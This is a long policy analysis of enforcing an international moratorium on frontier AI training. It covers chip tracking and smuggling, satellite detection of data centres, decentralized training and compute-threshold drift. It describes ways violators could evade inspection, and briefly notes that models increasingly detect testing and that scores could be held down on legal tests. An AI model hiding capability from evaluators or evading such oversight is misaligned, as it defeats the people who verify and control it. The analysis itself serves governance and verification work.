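Tracking could begin in the factory, where the manufacturer would give each chip an identity that is hard to remove or copy. Inspectors would record the chip after testing and packaging, when the server maker installs it, and when it reaches a monitored data centre. At each stage they would compare totals. If 100,000 chips left packaging in a month and inspectors could account for only 99,000 as installed, in transit, in storage or destroyed, they would know between which two stages the other 1,000 disappeared.

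Koopmanschap and Barten would add two rules. Exporters could not normally send chips or chip-making equipment outside the monitored system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They think these measures would be technically sufficient today, because governments could halt all AI chip production if tracking failed. They deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be severe. Some of the factories also make processors for phones and laptops, and Taiwan would be reluctant to let foreign governments close its most important company.

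The system would also need to get stricter over time. The theft of one truckload of chips is tolerable when a forbidden training run needs 20,000, but it would be a serious breach if better methods cut that number to a few hundred. Secret chip factories are not feasible at present, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain so in the coming years. Their analysis does not cover consumer graphics chips, which shops have already sold to millions of people.

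A tracking system that starts now would also miss the AI chips that companies have already sold. Barnett considers these much harder to track than new ones, and inspectors would have to find them by other means. Governments could require future chips to report their location or use. But according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, experts disagree about what it would take to make such features trustworthy enough for rival states to rely on. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

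### How much has leaked

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there are several years of evidence on how well such controls work. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from scattered reports.

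Prosecutors have caught a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty for their part in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. Other cases add to the total, but convictions would have to cover many times more chips to match the estimated flow.

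The largest controversy concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. In 2024 the US Commerce Department began to examine whether Megaspeed had routed chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The case later moved to the Justice Department. By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges, and the Commerce Department said that it had acted "strictly by the book".

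On that day two House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for at least 11 hours. He admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). A top House Republican also complained that Huang had "recanted" his earlier position on smuggling (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). By the committees' count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

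Two days later, senators from both parties publicly questioned Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the full exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

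Scott's question applies to any control that depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia probably knows more about its customers than any government does, but it earns money from every sale, including those it should have refused. A moratorium would therefore need inspectors who count chips at the factories instead of relying on the seller's own checks. Enforcement would also need to be faster than the Megaspeed inquiry, which had run for about two years without a public charge, because a large training run may take only about three months.

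### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. Scott described reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A tracking system that only recorded locations would not have detected this, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. Renting a chip this way is like hiring an excavator from a construction firm, because the equipment enters the country lawfully and the problem is who uses it afterwards.

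A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

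This is only a forecast, and it is too early to say how well the rule will work. If the forecast is roughly right, rented chips accounted for about half of Moonshot's pace, and losing them would slow the company but not stop it. The rule also adds to the work of enforcement, because officials now need to know who a data centre's customers are as well as where it is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible next step, in which developers would notify an authority before a large training run and cloud companies would check the notification before providing the chips. These checks would only work if they applied in every country with enough chips to rent out for such a run.

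### Slowing a rival and stopping everyone

The export controls are still useful despite smuggling. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 2 million advanced chips a year without the controls, but can get only 140,000, all smuggled, with the controls in place. Leaving aside rented and Chinese-made chips, the controls would have cut supply by 93%. A government that only wants to stay ahead of China might be satisfied with that, because each Chinese developer would have fewer chips for training, experiments and serving customers.

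The same 140,000 smuggled chips would be a serious problem for a moratorium. By the estimate given earlier, a seventh of that number, about 20,000, could be enough to train a frontier model. The world's stock of AI chips grew by roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so governments would have to account for more than 99.8% of new chips to keep a year's leakage below 20,000. They would have to do so every year, since a secret programme could save up chips over several years.

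This comparison somewhat understates how well a moratorium could be enforced. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, so a secret developer would probably get only a fraction of them. China's government also has little reason to help the United States enforce its export controls. If China joined a moratorium, its customs officers and police would be looking for smuggled chips, and far fewer might leak. If it stayed out, about as many chips would probably leak as under the export controls, or even more, since the Chinese state might buy them itself.

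Chinese chip production weakens both policies. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without EUV machines, which ASML cannot sell to China. Without these machines, it is harder to produce large numbers of competitive chips. If the industry catches up, export controls will do less to slow Chinese developers, and the controls have given those developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, though China could be quicker because it is copying a process that already works elsewhere.

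Inspectors enforcing a moratorium would have to be in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. An advanced chip factory is large and hard to hide, so inspecting one would probably be easier than finding smuggled chips, but it would require Beijing's consent. If Chinese factories outside the system made a million H100-equivalents a year, inspectors could track every chip from TSMC and still miss 50 times as many as a forbidden training run might need.

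## Finding unlicensed mines and undeclared data centres

Enforcing a ban requires someone to notice the forbidden activity and an official to act on the report. Satellite images show open gold pits clearly, but when a researcher told Colombian authorities where the pits were, illegal mining fell by only about 7%. Satellite images also show large data centres, but one with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents starts to look like any other building. 10,000 of these chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

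### How satellites find a pit

Gold miners leave bare ground and muddy pools, which both optical and radar satellites can detect, as the surveys of Ghana showed. *ELDOR* (2026), which presents a dataset for training software to recognise illegal gold mining in the Amazon, suggests using both kinds of image to identify possible mining sites, then surveying them with drones and having experts check the results. The checks are necessary because the software can mistake other cleared land for a mine and miss small mining structures.

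Images can also show whether a mine is industrial or small-scale. NASA's *The Large Footprint of Small-Scale Mining in Ghana* describes a study of south-western Ghana, which lost more than 160,000 hectares of vegetation between 2005 and 2019, about 28% of it to gold mining. Industrial mines are deep and fairly smooth, while small-scale miners leave many shallow holes. The researchers used elevation and texture to separate the two, and attributed 86% of the vegetation loss from mining to small-scale miners.

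A mine's depth and texture don't show whether the miner has a licence, because licensed and unlicensed crews dig the same gravel with the same excavators. *LAMES* (2026), another dataset of mine images, notes that deciding which mines are legal requires authorisation records. In Colombia, researchers lay a map of registered mining titles over the satellite map and count any mine outside a title as illegal. By that test, 82% of the country's mined area is illegal. The method depends on an accurate register, and it can't detect someone who digs inside another person's title.

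### What Colombian officials did with the alerts

*Technology and State Capacity* (Saavedra, 2022) reports an experiment on whether this information helps to stop illegal mining. The economist Santiago Saavedra randomly assigned 842 municipalities to four groups. He wrote to the mayors of 200 municipalities, to the air force about another 200, to both about a further 200, and to neither about the remaining 242. Each letter listed five places where software had detected a possible mine and asked the recipient to confirm whether there was one. He sent the letters in 2017, 2019 and 2021, with new locations each time.

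He used United Nations maps of gold mining from before and after the first letters. Experts had checked these maps, so errors in his own software could not distort the result. He divided the land into one-kilometre squares and measured the share of the mined area that lay outside legal titles. In the squares named in the letters, that share fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on who received the letter. It fell by 12 to 16 points in neighbouring squares but rose by 3 to 6 points elsewhere in the same municipalities. The differences in effect between letters to mayors and letters to the air force were too small to rule out chance.

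Illegal mining would have fallen by 11% without the increase elsewhere, but the net reduction was 7%, so displacement cancelled more than a third of the gain. That share is close to the highest estimate for La Pampa in Peru, but the operation there cut mining at the target by 70% to 90%. The letters achieved far less than that operation, though they were also far cheaper than deploying 1,500 police officers and soldiers. The estimates by square come from only 110 municipalities, because most of the 842 had no gold mines.

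The mayors' replies suggest one reason for the small effect. They were correct 98% of the time when the software had wrongly reported a mine, but only 27% of the time when there really was one. Laziness could explain part of this gap if some mayors answered "no mine" without checking. But mayors were also about 15 percentage points less likely to answer correctly about an illegal mine than about a legal one. Differences in distance or age did not make the illegal mines harder to check, so Saavedra suspects that some mayors were colluding with the miners. The air force's replies showed no clear difference in accuracy between legal and illegal mines.

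The letters seem to have worked partly by making officials feel watched. Letters with more correct locations did not reduce mining significantly more than letters full of errors. The economist Gabriel Englander, discussing the experiment in the World Bank's *Failing and succeeding at reducing illegal extraction with information*, concludes that mayors mainly feared the new technology would expose their inaction. Municipalities whose mayors received letters also recorded about twice as many complaints about illegal mining, though the evidence that they closed more mines is weak.

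Englander's own studies of illegal fishing found that better information had no effect. He points out that data on where boats fish won't help if the patrol vessels have no fuel. Ghana's patrols can reach many pits, but alerting an official who takes bribes from the miners may do more harm than sending no alert.

### How small a data centre can be and still stand out

A data centre doesn't leave a pit as a mine does, but it needs cooling equipment because its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how visible this equipment is at different sizes.

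| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

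A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers on such a small building are suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks ordinary, and at 100 the facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

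The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to establish where detection starts to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search might find smaller facilities. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find them. But a data centre would be harder to detect if a state was trying to hide it, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

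Software that checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them would also give inspectors 10,000 false alarms to investigate. In the Colombian municipalities that replied, only about half of the places listed in the letters were mines. A mayor can check five places, but an inspectorate with thousands to check would need some other way to shorten the list.

Electricity records could help an enforcer find undeclared data centres. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and these totals exclude other businesses with steady demand, such as cold-storage warehouses. A power company can see that a customer uses one megawatt day and night, but not whether the customer is training a model or refrigerating food. The enforcer can take satellite images without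 anyone's permission, but it needs power companies to share their records.

### Chips with known and unknown owners

Researchers can try to trace chips through sales records and company reports instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

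Knowing who owns AI chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, accounts for only 15% of the chips. The owner is often not the user, because many owners rent their chips out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also estimates chip use, but only by five leading developers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Nobody is likely to have gathered them all in one place, but they would be enough for 100 facilities of 10,000 chips each.

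These figures are much less reassuring than Krueger's claim that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of AI chips. Both could be true, because Epoch AI works from public information, while governments could order owners to declare their chips. But reaching 99.9% would require cooperation from most states that host large numbers of chips, including China.

### From a compute threshold to a building

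Treaty proposals usually set their limits in FLOP, while a satellite detects buildings. To convert one into the other, divide the training compute by the number of chips and by the operations each chip performs in a day:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × 86,400)

The table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second in practice, or 40% of an H100's maximum speed.

| Training compute | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
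|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | 792 years |

The assumed speed is reasonable, if slightly high. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses 30% of the maximum, which would make every time in the table a third longer. In *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research, which trains models over the internet, compared its method with an ordinary H100 cluster. Its figures imply that the ordinary cluster ran at about 34% of the maximum. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, would shorten the times.

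The choice of threshold therefore largely determines whether satellites are useful. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. A developer would need roughly 80,000 chips to exceed that limit within a year, and a facility that size is difficult to conceal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips can reach in a month. To compensate, the treaty would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the assumed speed.

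A public training run shows how little hardware this can involve. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena announced that its Marin project had begun training a model with 535 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that 23 billion of these are active at a time, the training data contains 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the main stage of training was due to end on 1 December. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. About 800 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in 90 days. A secret run of the same size would exceed the draft treaty's limit and could fit in a building that satellites would probably miss.

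The most advanced models need more than this, though less than many people thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have used more.

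According to the table, 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under ten months. A facility of about the smallest size that satellites reliably find could therefore train a model close to the 2026 frontier, if its developers had methods as good as Anthropic's. They would also need computing power for experiments and failed runs, which the table does not include. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, smaller facilities will be able to train such a model.

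### Inspectors, records and whistleblowers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres to count the chips, which satellites cannot see, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start these inspections immediately, whereas most of the technical alternatives need years of research. The host country would have to let the inspectors in.

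A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running permitted models, even from inside the building, just as an unlicensed gold pit can look like a licensed one in a photograph. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a record of what their chips do. Inspectors would check the record by rerunning some of the work, and the operator would have to show that the chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run.

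Inspectors would need nearly complete records of how a data centre's chips were used. At the assumed speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a single forbidden run. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99%. Scher and Thiergart consider this kind of verification difficult, partly because rival states would need a computer they both trusted to rerun the work without leaking secrets.

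People who work at a secret site may be a better source of information than its power bill. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and these methods can reveal a data centre's purpose as well as its location. They work less well for small sites, which employ fewer people. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63% at a site with 100 employees and 10% at a site with ten.

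Someone then has to act on the report. Scher and Thiergart focus mainly on violations by states, and a government that runs a secret data centre is in a similar position to a Colombian mayor who takes money from miners. It could claim that the building is a warehouse. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare therefore include challenge inspections, which let inspectors examine a suspicious site that the host has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse what should happen after a violation is found, although a ban has little force if violations have no consequences.

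### Training spread over many sites

The estimates so far assume that the chips are in one place. Developers usually keep them together because the chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, and ordinary internet connections are slow. Developers can now split a training run between several sites, using new methods that reduce how often the sites need to communicate and how much data they need to exchange.

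Splitting a training run across sites does not make it harder to detect if each site is enormous. Epoch AI has considered a ten-gigawatt run divided among large company-owned data centres, every one of which would be easy to find. Small sites are harder to detect. One hundred facilities with 100 H100-equivalents each have as many chips as one facility with 10,000, but no single building would stand out. Pluralis's training run over the internet was 63% as efficient as an ordinary H100 cluster. At that rate, the 100 small sites would need about 46 days for a run of 10^25 FLOP, compared with 29 days for the single facility.

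More sites mean more chances of discovery. If an enforcer had a 2% chance of finding each of 100 sites, and the chances were independent, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one. Whether that site led the enforcer to the others would depend on the records and staff found there.

Training runs over the internet are still small compared with those in large data centres. The table shows the largest of each kind known in 2026, with two smaller runs for comparison.

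| Training run | Hardware | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors over the internet, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Participants over the internet, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Marin 535B | Donated GPUs | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Grok 4 | Data centre of its developer, xAI | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, and the others are calculated with the rule of thumb used for Marin. Covenant-72B therefore took about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By that measure, the largest training run over the internet was almost three years behind ordinary open models, and further behind the frontier.

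The gap between training runs over the internet and frontier training may narrow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will happen that soon, because the organisers would have to persuade a great many people to contribute chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is far less than was used to train Grok 4, but 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

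The Covenant run could hardly have been secret, because anyone with suitable hardware could join, including an inspector, and the participants coordinated through a public blockchain. A government that spread a run across its own small sites would be much harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart expect violators of an agreement to try this, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for data centres. A tracked chip stays on the register however small the site that houses it.

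That approach also has a gap, because no proposed register could easily track consumer GPUs, which most contributors to Pluralis-8B used. The gap is small for now, since that model's training run took about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

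## How long a limit on AI capability holds

A moratorium is meant to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, but most proposals limit training compute instead. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold permits stronger models every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a model that needs 100 times the permitted compute today could be trained within the limit in about two and a half years.

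The comparison with mining mostly fails here. Ghana's regulators did have to write a new rule for the chanfang in 2025. But the digging needed to produce an ounce of gold does not fall to a sixth of its previous level each year, and Ghana's ban failed for other reasons. The evidence on how long a limit holds therefore comes almost entirely from AI.

### Why proposals limit compute

Regulators who want to limit capability usually set a compute threshold because they can check it before training. Barnett says such a threshold works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors monitor and any model a developer can train below the threshold is safe. Both conditions become harder to meet as training methods improve.

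Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in the four international proposals that set any. The strictest proposal is the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The other three are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Lighter rules above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | – |
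| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^19 FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licensing) | 10^20 FLOP a second |

The two high limits come with a licensing system. Miotti and Aguirre would let approved developers train models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Frontier development could therefore continue under supervision, whereas the draft treaty would stop it at once.

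Miotti's proposal is stricter than its headline figure because it limits computing speed to 10^19 FLOP a second, about the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a training run would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with about four months under Aguirre's speed limit.

### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose methods improve by a factor *a* each year, so that developers need only 1/*a* as much compute for the same capability. After *t* years, a fixed threshold C permits any model that would have needed C × *a*^*t* at the start. A model that needs R today therefore comes within the threshold after:

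t = ln(R/C) ÷ ln(a)

The table gives the result for three rates of progress.

| Yearly improvement | Model needs 10 times the threshold today | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At the middle rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP prohibits a given model for 3.9 years longer than a limit of 10^27 FLOP. This is a strong argument for a low limit, although it also covers far more developers.

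The number of chips needed falls at the same rate. If methods improve sixfold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,000 after about 15 months, few enough for satellites to miss. After two and a half years it will need 100. Newer chips reduce the number further, since each does more work than an H100.

### Where the rates come from

The sixfold figure is Ho, Denain and colleagues' central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single capability score for each model. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family differ in size but share the same methods and data, so the differences in their scores show the effect of extra compute alone.

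On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute. Frontier models' scores rose by a further 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute would predict. A year of better methods therefore raised scores as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The estimated improvements for the three families are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the twentyfold result, which comes from the newest family, but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, their central estimate rose to ninefold. That may be the better figure for enforcement, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold would choose the most efficient methods.

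Their results also suggest that a compute threshold that left research untouched might cut the pace of progress by a little less than half. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year.

Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so a regulator could not say whether a threshold with a hundredfold margin would last one year or four.

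### The models of 2026

Recent disclosures from Anthropic suggest that algorithmic progress has already made the higher compute thresholds too high to cover some frontier models. Kaplan writes that this progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that this total includes the reinforcement learning after initial training. Anthropic therefore built stronger models than xAI's Grok 4, a year after it, with less than a fifth of the compute.

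A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of these Claude models, and their developer could have used at least ten times as much compute without breaking it. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would probably have stopped the strongest of them. But if methods keep improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained within that lower limit by mid-2029.

When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Both thresholds determine which models regulators should oversee, not which ones they should ban. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the higher threshold could miss some capable models. McCandlish expects the lower one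 to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Progress may also have sped up since Ho and colleagues collected their data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than it had from 2022 until then. The figures come from one company's test on its own code, and larger training runs may explain part of the change. Broader measures of capability showed much less acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

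METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more direct evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic. According to AP (2026), METR concluded that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier. If methods now advance as far in one year as they used to in two, a sixfold yearly gain becomes 36-fold, and a hundredfold margin lasts 1.3 years instead of 2.6. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

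### Other ways past a threshold

A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Reasoning models work this way, and Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier in the year after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A limit on training compute does not count this extra computation, so governments might have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them. But Barnett notes that a dangerous amount of extra computation might need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

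A model's training compute does not reflect what it gains from distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Suppose a company spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^24 FLOP. The small model benefits from the first run, but a rule that counts only its own training would class it as harmless. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason, so their sixfold figure does not include gains from distillation.

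During a moratorium, distillation would mostly help developers catch up with existing models, but it would still make the most advanced capabilities of the time available to people with little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers may train on, or which models may produce it. Inspectors could look for such text with detection software, but Scher expects improvements in training data to be hard to detect.

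Published weights have a similar effect. Anyone who downloads a model benefits from all the compute its developer used to train it and needs to add only a little more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training, while Miotti's proposal requires a licence for changes that increase a model's capability. Both rules would be hard to enforce against someone who has a copy of the weights and a few untracked chips.

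AI systems that do AI research may be the most serious threat to a lasting limit on AI capability. Most proposals would let people keep using existing models, and a training threshold would not stop a company from having thousands of copies look for better methods. Barnett warns that a model capable of automating this research could drive rapid progress without any large training run.

### Lowering the threshold

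The simplest way to keep the same capability ceiling as methods improve is to divide the threshold by *a* every year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP and assuming sixfold progress a year, the threshold would be 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 4.6 × 10^23 after three and 1.3 × 10^22 after five. The last figure is half the compute that Pluralis-8B took, mostly on consumer GPUs, so a rule that at first applied to a few companies would by then apply to hobbyists too.

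Koopmanschap and Barten argue that some enforcement would survive such a decline. Inspectors could still track new chips from the factory and monitor declared data centres, though at greater cost. The search for hidden sites would fail first. A low threshold is therefore easier to maintain if governments register nearly all chips before it falls.

The regulator would also have to guess the rate of progress. If it assumed threefold progress a year and the true rate was sixfold, after three years the permitted models would match ones that once needed eight times the original limit. If it guessed too high, it would forbid harmless work. It could correct the schedule by testing the best models trained just below the limit, but then it would rely on capability tests.

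### Testing capability directly

A law could limit a model's score on a test instead of the compute used to train it. This would cover every cause of drift, because the limit would apply however a developer reached the score. Tests can already be used to rank models fairly well. Ho and colleagues' single score predicted results well on benchmarks that many models had taken, although Claude models did better than expected at coding and worse on a test that involves images.

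Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can say whether one gain is twice as large as another. This is a bigger problem for measuring the speed of progress than for enforcing a ceiling, which only requires an inspector to tell whether a model is above it. But Lewis also points out that every benchmark measures only something related to capability. A developer could therefore keep a model's score down on the legal test while improving the model at everything else.

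Proving that a model is below the limit is harder. Testers can show that a model has a capability if it scores high, but a low score may only mean that they failed to get its best performance. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and a developer can train a model further after it passes. Scher concludes that putting an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities is not currently feasible.

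For a while, developers could point to difficult tests that their models failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how such tests became harder to find in early 2026, as models began to reach the limit of even METR's tests of long tasks. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer show how far their abilities exceed what it measures.

Tests may be more useful for alerting inspectors when a company's models improve during a moratorium without a declared reason. Ho and colleagues tried a version of this on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. Such a signal could justify an investigation, but it would not be enough evidence for a court to convict.

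### A limit on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should compare their progress by perplexity, a measure equivalent to pretraining loss. They would agree on common limits and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss reflects improvements in methods as well as compute, so the capability allowed under a loss limit would rise more slowly than under a compute threshold.

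However, pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital reports two examples from Kaplan's reply. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

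Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a sentence equally well, but one splits it into 20 pieces and the other into 13, the first has a lower loss per piece and would wrongly appear closer to the limit. Inspectors could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

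Deliberate cheating would be harder to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a high loss, but keep nearly all of its real ability. They support a limit on loss but consider other proposals better.

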